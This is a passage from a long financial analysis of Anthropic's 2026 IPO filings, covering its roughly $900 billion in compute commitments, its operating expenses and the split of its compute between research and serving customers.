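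On 2 November Anthropic put its total purchase commitments and signed leases at about $895.4 billion. The company said "substantially all" of this is for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment eight days later raised the total slightly (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

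| | Filing of 2 November | Filing of 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Due before 2031, including the first year | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Due from 2031 onwards | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |

The $65 billion from the Series H is about 7% of either total. It would cover roughly 11 months of the payments due in the first year. Payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and at that rate $65 billion would last less than seven months.

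Anthropic had also signed much of this before it announced the round. The Broadcom notes date from March, the Amazon contract from April and the first SpaceX agreement from early May. So when Anthropic told investors in May that their money would expand compute, it was partly describing orders it had already placed. New and amended contracts after 30 June added about $245 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub.

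About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain because it comes from contracts that one side can already terminate, or that depend on something else happening first, such as a partner finding finance or a building. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, for example, that about $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda fails to secure its lease, and that Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain amount falls in the first year. The remaining $65.5 billion for that year is hard for Anthropic to avoid, and is almost exactly the size of the Series H.

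SpaceX's cancellable months do not seem to be in the $213.8 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would receive $12.4 billion between June and September 2027, three times the uncertain amount for the first year. Either Anthropic counts those months as firm because nobody can give notice yet, or it leaves them out of the total. If it counts them as firm, it has more room to cut its bills than the $213.8 billion suggests.

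### Why the earlier figures were lower

The prospectus of 26 October had a blank where the total should have been, so journalists made their own. They counted different things.

The $518 billion figure came from the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. It covers six partners, and Almazora lists amounts that add up to it: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI and $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up the 80% that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave almost the same total. Some of these contracts later grew, and Anthropic signed others.

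Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion is the sum of two items from the October prospectus: $417 billion of compute contracts, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figures for the same day of $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not started.

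Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the company's compute commitments at up to $750 billion including leased chips, with at least $475 billion of that for cloud purchases. Three days later, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gave $800 billion. The October prospectus lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on 30 June, $321.4 billion of leases and $245 billion signed afterwards. These add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns against adding them because the categories overlap.

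The November total replaced all of these, since Anthropic calculated it and included both purchases and leases. But it covers payments promised over almost 20 years, so comparing it with one year's revenue or one funding round makes it look more alarming than the payment schedule does.

### How much is too much?

Rao said, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." A company that buys too little cannot serve its customers and falls behind its rivals. It has to choose before it knows the demand, and when a business grows this fast, small errors in its growth forecast compound. After 18 months, demand is 5.6 times as large if it grows 10% a month and 12.4 times as large if it grows 15%. A company that orders for 10% growth and gets 15% will have less than half the compute it needs, while the reverse error will leave it with more than twice what it needs.

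Anthropic calls this range of possible futures the "cone of uncertainty", and the range for its own revenue is wide. Cape Fear Advisors projected that revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as it did over the summer, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's contracts for that year cost about $70 billion in either case.

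According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expected to beat about nine times in ten. That would let it pay its bills even in a bad year but leave it short of compute in most others.

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026. The Information reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company, which scrambled to find more capacity. In April, OpenAI publicly called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep". Anthropic rented some capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. The company admits in its filing that it has underestimated its needs before.

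In a later interview, Rao said Anthropic wanted to be towards the top end of the range of outcomes, which suggests a bolder approach. He and Amodei may have meant different things. A company can make firm promises for the low scenario and keep options for the high one, and the SpaceX contract and the $213.8 billion of uncertain commitments fit this. But purchase commitments also grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026. Either the low scenario rose a great deal after such a strong half-year or Anthropic became more willing to take risks, and the published figures fit both explanations.

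There is a good case for the larger orders. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* argues that every server Anthropic switches on sooner could be extremely profitable, and the company currently earns well over a dollar of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute. That average shows that the existing capacity pays for itself, but it is weaker evidence that demand for the tenth gigawatt will be as strong as demand for the first.

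Kahn raises the opposite worry, that Anthropic is bound by purchase commitments that its customers have not matched. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of 2025 revenue. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future business, while Anthropic had purchase commitments of $265.6 billion, almost $25 for every dollar its customers had promised.

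Fixed bills also magnify the effect of revenue changes on profit. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic's finances improved because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. The same fixed costs would hurt its finances if sales fell or competition forced it to lower its prices. By one measure, growth has already slowed, since quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by $6.8 billion in the second.

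Anthropic's main reply is that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". It can also move work between different makers' chips, put off chip orders for its new buildings, and drop SpaceX in 2027 when cheaper capacity arrives. And it is trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with a guaranteed minimum, in return for lower prices. These contracts would be the most direct fix for the mismatch, but $10.8 billion is a small start.

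The argument from the chip shortage is the weaker part of this reply. While chips are scarce, a company with too many might find someone to take them over, as SpaceX told regulators it could. But if demand for AI fell generally, every supplier would have spare capacity at once, and Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments.

A rough test is to assume that revenue stays at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in some $288 billion and owe $447.5 billion for compute, a gap of about $159 billion. The company had roughly $249 billion after the November listing, so it could cover the gap and have about $90 billion left for salaries and everything else over more than four years. That would be tight but perhaps possible, especially if some of the uncertain contracts fell through. If revenue dropped by half and stayed there,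 the gap would be about $303 billion, and Anthropic would have to renegotiate, borrow or default. Without the Series H, the $90 billion left over in the first case would be $25 billion.

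## How much of Anthropic's spending is compute?

Compute was about 55% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, or $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion. Those expenses exclude paper losses on convertible notes but include the non-cash costs of paying staff in stock and matching their donations. Without those two costs, compute's share was about 64%.

### Expenses and commitments

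A purchase commitment becomes an expense only as the company uses the capacity. Suppose a company signs a three-year contract in January for chips that will be ready on 1 July, at $1 million a month. When it signs, it has a commitment of $36 million and no expense. By the end of December it has used the chips for six months, so it has recorded $6 million of expense and still has a commitment of $30 million. The company may pay at a different time from either the signing or the expense. If it pays the supplier $12 million in advance in June, its expense is still $1 million a month from July.

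Rent that rises over time further widens the gap between the expense a company records and the cash it pays. US accounting rules spread the cost of an ordinary lease evenly over its term, so a company whose rent goes up every year records more expense than it pays in the early years and less in the later ones. Some of Anthropic's data-centre contracts have prices that rise in this way.

The compute Anthropic used in the third quarter cost $9.9 billion, about 1% of the $895.4 billion of commitments that ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported alongside that quarter's revenue. The compute expense will almost certainly grow. Four quarters at the third quarter's rate would cost $39.5 billion, while about $70 billion of the commitments falls due in the year after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments,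 $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside the commitment total.

### Operating expenses, quarter by quarter

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in the amended prospectus of 2 November. The table shows figures that Sacra, Nolan and Rijo took from that filing, and others calculated from those figures, which are marked (d).

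| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.731 | 11.555 | 16.956 | 33.242 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.667 (d) | 0.974 | −0.567 | −1.260 |
| Total operating expenses | 6.4 (d) | 10.6 | 17.5 | 34.5 (d) |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 (d) | 5.6 (d) | 9.863 | 18.808 |
| Everything else | 3.0 (d) | 5.0 (d) | 7.7 (d) | 15.7 (d) |
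| Compute's share of operating expenses | 53% (d) | 53% (d) | 56% (d) | 55% (d) |

The derived figures come from unrounded numbers, so a column can be out by 0.1.

Operating expenses are revenue minus operating profit. For the nine months, revenue of $33.242 billion and an operating loss of $1.260 billion give expenses of $34.502 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1.667 billion in the first quarter. Adding that loss to first-quarter revenue of $4.731 billion gives expenses of $6.398 billion for the quarter.

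EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts compute expense for the first half of the year at $8.945 billion. Sacra reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute expense, which makes the expense about $5.56 billion and leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter. Parekh gives the same ratio as 48 cents of compute for every dollar of revenue.

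These interim accounts are unaudited, and the annual report could revise them. The table also leaves out any compute costs that Anthropic records outside operating expenses. These probably include the interest on Broadcom's notes, since companies normally treat interest as a financing cost.

Compute's share of Anthropic's operating expenses barely changed during 2026, but it was much higher a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute. Its revenue was $1.163 billion and its operating loss, according to Parekh, was about $2.1 billion. Its operating expenses were therefore about $3.3 billion, and compute made up a little over 70% of them. By the first half of 2026, compute expense had grown to 3.8 times its earlier level, and all other operating expenses had grown to more than eight times theirs. Compute's share fell even though Anthropic was signing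 enormous compute contracts during that year.

Revenue grew faster than either. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. These figures include compute unrelated to customers' requests, so Sacra warns against treating the 58 cents as the cost of serving customers and inferring a gross margin of 42%. The cost of serving them is lower, by an amount that depends on how much of the compute went to research.

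### Staff, stock and donations

Anthropic's other operating expenses came to about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) attributes $1.07 billion of this to stock-based compensation (pay in the form of shares) and $1.96 billion to charitable contributions. The contributions are the donation-matching charge that Anthropic rounds to $2.0 billion.

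That leaves about $4.6 billion for salaries, sales and marketing, offices, lawyers and everything else. Reports on the prospectus do not break this sum down further, although the filing itself may. Cash pay and marketing together therefore came to at most about $4.6 billion in the quarter, unless Anthropic counts some of its staff under compute and infrastructure.

Stock-based pay is likely to become a much bigger expense. Anthropic pays employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to those who stay for a set time, and it records their value as an expense over that time. On 30 September it had $32.3 billion still to record, 30 times the third-quarter charge for stock-based pay and about half the size of the Series H.

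Anthropic may have to record some of the expense of staff shares all at once. Private companies often promise shares that staff get only if the company is sold or listed, and US rules let the company record no expense until that happens. It must then record the expense for all the time staff have already worked. If Anthropic's awards have a condition like this, the November listing will add a large one-off expense to its fourth-quarter accounts, and compute will look like a smaller share of its costs even if the company is using more chips than before.

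In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats the donation matching as a cost to shareholders and a sign of how much money is about to reach nonprofits. The label "non-cash" suggests that Anthropic will match donations with shares, which would shrink the other shareholders' stakes, as stock-based pay and converted notes do.

### Compute's share without the non-cash items

The Series H raised cash, so a calculation of what such money pays for should exclude non-cash costs. This is possible for all three quarters because Anthropic publishes an adjusted operating income that leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions.

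In the third quarter, the two items add up to $3.03 billion. Excluding them turns the operating loss of $567 million into an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, the figure Deutscher (2026) gives in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 19% in the second quarter implies an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion. The unadjusted profit was $974 million, so the excluded items were about $1.2 billion. Parekh puts the adjusted profit for the whole first half at $1.6 billion, so Anthropic made an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter, after excluding about $1.1 billion.

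| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock-based pay and charitable contributions | 1.1 (d) | 1.2 (d) | 3.0 | 5.3 (d) |
| Operating expenses without them | 5.3 (d) | 9.4 (d) | 14.5 (d) | 29.2 (d) |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 (d) | 5.6 (d) | 9.863 | 18.808 |
| All other costs | 1.9 (d) | 3.8 (d) | 4.6 (d) | 10.4 (d) |
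| Compute's share | 64% (d) | 59% (d) | 68% (d) | 64% (d) |

The first-quarter share could be off by a point or two because it is calculated from rounded margins. The change between the second and third quarters is too large to come from rounding. Costs other than stock and donations rose by about $5.1 billion, and compute made up $4.3 billion (84%) of the increase. The first table shows little of the rise in compute's share because the donation charge increased the total in the same quarter.

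Even 64% is not exactly compute's share of cash spending. Chip rent that Anthropic pays with Broadcom's notes is an expense now but takes cash only years later, and the company pays some other bills before or after the quarter in which it records them. But 64% is closer to the cash share than 55% is, and the gap between the two figures shows why it matters which total a quoted percentage refers to.

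### Why Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, a fall of about $1.5 billion. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but costs rose by about $6.9 billion. Compute accounted for $4.3 billion of that increase, stock-based pay and donations for $1.8 billion, and all other costs for $0.8 billion.

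In the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the loss "primarily" to the $2.0 billion of donation matching and "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments". The company says this compute currently costs significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute Anthropic rented. Deutscher calls it a charge, which suggests a one-off penalty on top of normal costs, and also gives the operating loss as $536 million, where the filing has $567 million. If Anthropic had not rented the machines, it would have saved $5.0 billion but lost whatever revenue and research they made possible. The extra cost is only the difference between the short-term and long-term prices, which the reports on the filing do not give.

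Anthropic would have broken even, instead of losing $567 million, if it had got the same compute for $4.43 billion. So if short-term prices were at least 13% above long-term ones, the premium alone was at least as big as the loss. A company that describes a price as "significantly more" probably means a gap larger than 13%.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter. The donations explain the quarter's loss, but not the fall in adjusted margin from 19% to 15%, which excludes them. At a 19% margin, Anthropic's adjusted profit would have been about $3.2 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Anthropic attributes the gap to expensive compute. Lower prices for Claude may also have contributed. Nolan reports that price cuts with new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the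 two quarters, though extra usage may have made up for some of that.

Short-term deals made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, assuming the compute line includes their whole $5.0 billion cost. The other half was about $4.9 billion, less than total compute spending in the second quarter. So unless spending under the long-term contracts fell between the two quarters, at least $0.7 billion of the second quarter's compute spending was also on short-term deals.

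Much of this may be the SpaceX contract, which at its original price would have cost $3.75 billion over the three months. That Anthropic counts it as a short-term commitment is not confirmed in reports on the filing, but the contract's size, May start and 90-day notice period are all consistent with that.

Nolan writes that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. That would lower the price of each unit of compute, but Anthropic's total compute spending would still rise if its usage grew enough.

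### The accounting definition of research and development

The compute line records how much Anthropic spent on compute, but doesn't show what it used the compute for. Its total research and development expense would give a better indication of that. Topic 730 of the Accounting Standards Codification, the US rulebook for company accounts, requires companies to disclose this total for each period. Many technology companies report it on its own line, and others put it in the notes. The reports on Anthropic's prospectus quote the compute line but not this total, which may well be in parts of the filing they don't discuss.

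The rule defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new product or service, or to a major improvement in an existing one. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. Research and development costs cover the pay, including stock, of the people who do this work, plus materials, equipment, outside contractors and a reasonable share of overheads. They exclude general management, market research, routine changes to existing products and fixing faults in a product already on sale.

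Applied to an AI company, this definition takes in the following:

- Chips that the company rents to train a new model or to run an experiment count, even if the experiment fails.
- Chips that answer paying customers' requests do not count.
- A copy of Claude that writes code for Anthropic's own researchers counts if they are building a new model, although the chips are doing the same kind of computation as they would for a customer.
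- Small updates to a model that customers already use are a matter of judgment, because the rule separates significant improvements from routine ones.

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so it can classify the rent by how the compute is used. Buying chips would complicate the accounting, because a company that buys equipment with other possible uses spreads the cost over several years and counts each year's portion as research only while researchers are using the equipment. Even with rented chips, Anthropic must choose a rule for dividing the cost when the same chips train models at some times and serve customers at others, and a different reasonable rule would give a different total for research.

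Research and development is also a broader category than the "frontier research" or "safety and interpretability research" in Anthropic's funding announcements. It would include work on a new Claude Code feature. It would normally include a safety study too, but the rule does not require a company to report safety work separately.

### Why compute and research overlap

Every dollar of operating expense belongs in one cell of this table, based on what it bought (such as compute, salaries or office rent) and what it was for (such as research, serving customers or selling).

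| | For research | For customers and running the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Training runs, experiments, safety studies | Answering customers' requests |
| Everything else | Researchers' pay, data for training | Sales staff, advertising, lawyers, donation matching |

In the accounts, compute made up 55% of operating expenses over the nine months, and everything else made up 45%. The research and development figure would give total research spending, including the compute used for research. Comparing spending on compute with spending on research therefore counts research compute on both sides.

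A hypothetical company spends $100 million, including $55 million on compute. Its researchers use $35 million of that compute and another $20 million of pay and data, so research also costs $55 million. Compute and research then add up to $110 million, more than the whole budget, because both figures include the $35 million of research compute. The company could raise both shares at once by renting more chips for its researchers, and it could raise the compute share while cutting research by moving chips to customers.

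For the same reason, we can infer little about research spending from compute's share without knowing how much of the compute went to research. Research could have been at most 45% of operating expenses in those nine months if all of Anthropic's compute had gone to customers, and would have been at least 55% if all of it had gone to research.

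## How much of the compute goes to research, and how much to customers?

Research probably took about half of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, although any share from two-fifths to two-thirds is plausible. The best available estimate for 2025 is about 60%. Anthropic's finance chief explained how the company divides its chips but gave no percentages, so both figures depend on assumptions about the cost of answering customers' requests.

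### Six jobs for the same chips

Anthropic uses its chips for at least six kinds of work.

| Job | What the chips do |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments | Train small models, or run short tests on large ones, to find out which ideas work |
| Pretraining | Build a new model by making it predict the next piece of text, over and over, across a huge collection of writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model towards what scored well |
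| Safety studies | Test how a model behaves and examine what happens inside it |
| Staff use | Run Claude for Anthropic's own employees |
| Customers' requests | Run Claude for people and companies outside |

The first four are research compute and the last is serving compute. Staff use is a mixture, because a researcher who has Claude write code for the next model is doing research, but a tax specialist who has it automate paperwork is not. Both uses are common at Anthropic. In May 2026 Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said Claude Code wrote more than 90% of the company's code, and that the heaviest Claude user on his team was probably the head of tax.

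Rao made these remarks in *Krishna Rao* (O'Shaughnessy, 2026), an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best released on 13 May, 15 days before Anthropic announced the Series H. Sozai's transcript of the episode is the fullest public account of how Anthropic allocates its compute.

### How chips change jobs

Rao said Anthropic may use the same chip to answer customers in the morning and to develop models in the afternoon or evening. Counting chips at one moment can therefore give a misleading split. If 1,000 chips serve customers for ten hours a day and researchers for the other fourteen, a count during the customer hours would show no chips doing research, even though research gets 58% of the chip-hours over the whole day.

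A few spare hours each night are of little use to a large pretraining run, which uses thousands of chips together for weeks. They are better suited to small experiments and much reinforcement learning work, which can start and stop more easily.

The type of chip also matters. The newest chips may run the best and fastest Claude models or train new ones, and reinforcement learning also needs CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any computer, which can run the model's practice environments. But Rao said Anthropic's own software lets it use all three of its chip families, Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, for every purpose. This flexibility took years to build, and he said that a year or two earlier the company would have struggled to use a sudden delivery of mixed chips.

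A contract for a particular chip reveals little about what Anthropic will do with it, because chips are largely interchangeable. Rao said the SpaceX capacity would help Anthropic expand its service to individual users in particular. But if SpaceX's machines take over customers' requests, the machines that used to handle them become available for research.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

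Even the kind of calculation a chip performs doesn't reveal whether it is working for researchers or customers. Suppose Anthropic wants Claude to get better at fixing software bugs. In simplified form, reinforcement learning would go like this:

1. The company gives the model a faulty program inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm.
2. The model writes 100 attempted fixes.
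3. Software tests each attempt and gives it a score, called the reward.
4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and then moves on to another bug.

In the second step, the chips do the same work they would do for a paying programmer. Only the last step is training in the narrow sense. Rao described reinforcement learning as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". He added that a model that answers customers more cheaply also makes reinforcement learning cheaper.

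Dividing compute into training and inference is therefore different from dividing it between research and customers. If a company gives half its compute to research and uses 60% of that half to generate attempts, inference accounts for 80% of its compute, although customers get only 50%. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a forecast, *Tokenomics Model*, that splits hardware demand into inference and training. Anyone using it to estimate research spending would first need to know whether it counts such attempts as inference or training.

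### How Anthropic decides who gets them

Rao said Anthropic uses its compute in three ways: developing models, speeding up the company's own work, and serving customers. He said the teams meet often to discuss the split. Each team explains what it would do with more capacity, they compare the likely returns, and the company can change the allocation at fairly short notice.

Rao said there is a level of compute for model development "that we will not go below", even if that makes it harder to serve customers. He did not say what the level is. O'Shaughnessy, the interviewer, suggested that a naive guess might be a third for each use and asked how far the shares vary. Rao answered by describing how the company decides.

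His most useful clue about size was that if employees stopped using Claude, Anthropic "could serve billions of dollars of revenue with that compute". The company's run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion by the end of March. If "billions" meant $3 billion to $6 billion a year, and employees' requests needed as much compute per dollar as customers' did, staff use would equal 10% to 20% of the compute used to serve customers. This is a loose estimate from an offhand remark, but it suggests that staff use is too large to ignore.

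Rao also said that if Anthropic suddenly received much more compute, it would probably divide it about the same way as before. The Series H announcement described the compute expansion as a way to meet growing demand for Claude, but by Rao's account, model development and staff would also receive part of any new capacity.

He objected to separating the costs. Serving a customer brings in revenue today, he argued, while developing a model may bring it in six months later, so investors should look at the return on all the compute together. He has a point, since Claude would soon lose customers if Anthropic stopped improving it. But investors have a good reason to want the split, because in a bad year a company can postpone a training run, whereas cutting the compute that serves customers loses revenue immediately. A combined figure also lets Anthropic avoid showing how profitable its existing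 products are.

### Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025

Epoch AI has published the clearest estimate of the split. It put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. Research compute made up 42% of all spending and 60% of compute spending.

The figures come from The Information's reporting on projections Anthropic had made by December 2025. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and the write-down of assets, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI counted as all of its research compute. Epoch AI also used a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving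 customers, so those costs were 60% of $4.5 billion, or $2.7 billion.

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". They rest on second-hand reports of a projection that Anthropic labelled "optimistic", and two of the assumptions could understate research's share. "Training" may not include every experiment. The $2.7 billion for serving compute may also be too high, because the direct cost of serving customers usually includes non-chip expenses such as customer support and payment fees.

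The prospectus allows a partial check of Epoch AI's figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, including $2.545 billion in the first nine months, when compute cost $4.381 billion. Fourth-quarter revenue was therefore $2.04 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this was 0.69 times the quarter's compute expense, which makes the expense about $2.96 billion. (He also writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents per dollar of infrastructure costs, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Compute for the whole year then comes to about $7.3 billion, 8% more than Epoch AI's figure.

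Total costs were probably also higher than Epoch AI's estimate of $9.7 billion. Compute made up a little over 70% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2025. If that share held all year, total expenses were about $10.3 billion.

The correction changes the split between research and customers only slightly. If all of the missing $0.5 billion went to research, research's share of compute would rise from 60% to 63%. If it all went to serving customers' requests, research's share would fall to 56%. The leaked projections were close on total compute, so the main doubt is whether the reported training cost and gross margin were right, which can't be determined from the published accounts.

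### MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI

Epoch AI made the same breakdown for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that went public in January 2026. Those figures come from the companies' listing documents, so they are much more reliable than the ones for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
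| Expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving compute | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2,900 million (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Research as a share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Research took a smaller share of compute where revenue covered more of the costs. Z.ai's revenue was 9% of its expenses, MiniMax's was 17% and Anthropic's was 46%. This makes sense because a company has to develop a model before it can sell much of it, while serving costs grow with sales. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its operating expenses, so its research share would probably be well below 60% if the pattern held. But three companies of such different sizes are weak evidence for a trend,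 and Anthropic could choose to spend its new revenue on more research.

OpenAI would be the best comparison, but its published figures aren't detailed enough. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives numbers from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, of which about $17 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's recorded cost of revenue. The paper doesn't divide the spending between research and serving customers.

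### What the revenue-to-compute ratio measures

Anthropic's prospectus reports its compute efficiency, which it defines as revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. This ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. The table adds earlier quarters, with figures calculated from the sources marked (d).

| | Revenue | Compute expense | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
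| Third quarter 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion (d) | 0.68 (d) |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $2.04 billion (d) | $2.96 billion (d) | 0.69 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion (d) | 1.40 (d) |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion (d) | 2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

The ratio does not give a gross margin, because the compute expense also covers experiments, training runs and staff use.

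Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and spends $30 million on compute for customers and $20 million on compute for research. Its ratio of revenue to compute spending is 2.0. If it doubles its research spending the next year and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 1.43, but its margin on serving customers, counting only compute costs, stays at 70%. A falling ratio can mean that customers have become less profitable, that the company is doing more research, or that its compute has become more expensive.

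The third-quarter fall probably has more than one cause. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have needed about $8.2 billion of compute to support its third-quarter revenue, $1.7 billion less than it spent. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute could account for the whole difference if it cost about 52% more than compute under the long contracts. At a 25% premium, it would account for $1 billion, and the other $0.7 billion would be due to additional research, lower prices for Claude or underused machines.

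Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while its compute expense rose by about 15%. Rao confirmed in the interview that the company had not added much compute in that period. Anthropic either earned far more from each chip it used for customers, moved chips from research to customers, or did both.

### Estimates for 2026

None of the reports on Anthropic's accounts gives a percentage for 2026. The closest is Downing's article on the October filing. According to its headline, the filing shows most of Anthropic's compute going to research and development, but the headline gives no figure or period. If it describes the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $4.5 billion on compute to serve customers, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its margin on serving customers, counting only the cost of compute, would then have been above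 72%.

SemiAnalysis gets similar margins with a different method. It models how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a chip can process, and compares the cost with what customers pay. It estimates that large AI companies' margins on inference rose from under 40% to over 70% within a few months. Each new generation of chips costs more, but processes so many more tokens that the cost per token falls. Customers have also begun to use models for long tasks with many steps, in which much of the input repeats. The system can store its work on the repeated input and reuse it, which costs less than processing it again.

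Fireside Alpha (2026) reports that in July, SemiAnalysis's staff put Anthropic's gross margin at 85% or more on its API, the service that lets other companies build Claude into their own software. Subscriptions are less profitable and may lose money. By the same account, a customer who used the full allowance of a $200-a-month plan would get about $8,000 of Claude usage at API prices. At an 85% margin, that usage would cost Anthropic $1,200 to provide, six times what the customer pays, although most subscribers presumably use much less.

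Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gave a more cautious figure in an interview reported in Podcast Digest's *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens*. He thought Anthropic's gross margin had risen from the 30s at the start of the year to at least about 72%, and that it might be higher because some of the added compute had gone to research. He credited the rise partly to demand so strong that Anthropic could tighten usage limits and keep its customers.

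These three estimates all come from one firm, which sells its model to investors, so they are not independent. The firm's record on Anthropic's third quarter was mixed. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic made about $2.5 billion on its adjusted measure, but it had an operating loss when stock-based pay and donation matching were included.

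Rao's guaranteed minimum for model development allows a check that does not depend on SemiAnalysis. At a gross margin of 40% in the fourth quarter of 2025, serving customers would have taken about $1.2 billion of the $2.96 billion of compute, leaving $1.7 billion for research and other uses. If Anthropic never cut those uses below $1.7 billion, it had at most $3.8 billion of compute for customers in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.56 billion, so its margin was at least 67%. Rao never said what the minimum is, however, and it may be lower than $1.7 billion. Even so, a large rise in margins is easier to believe than deep cuts in research while revenue was growing rapidly.

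### A range for the third quarter of 2026

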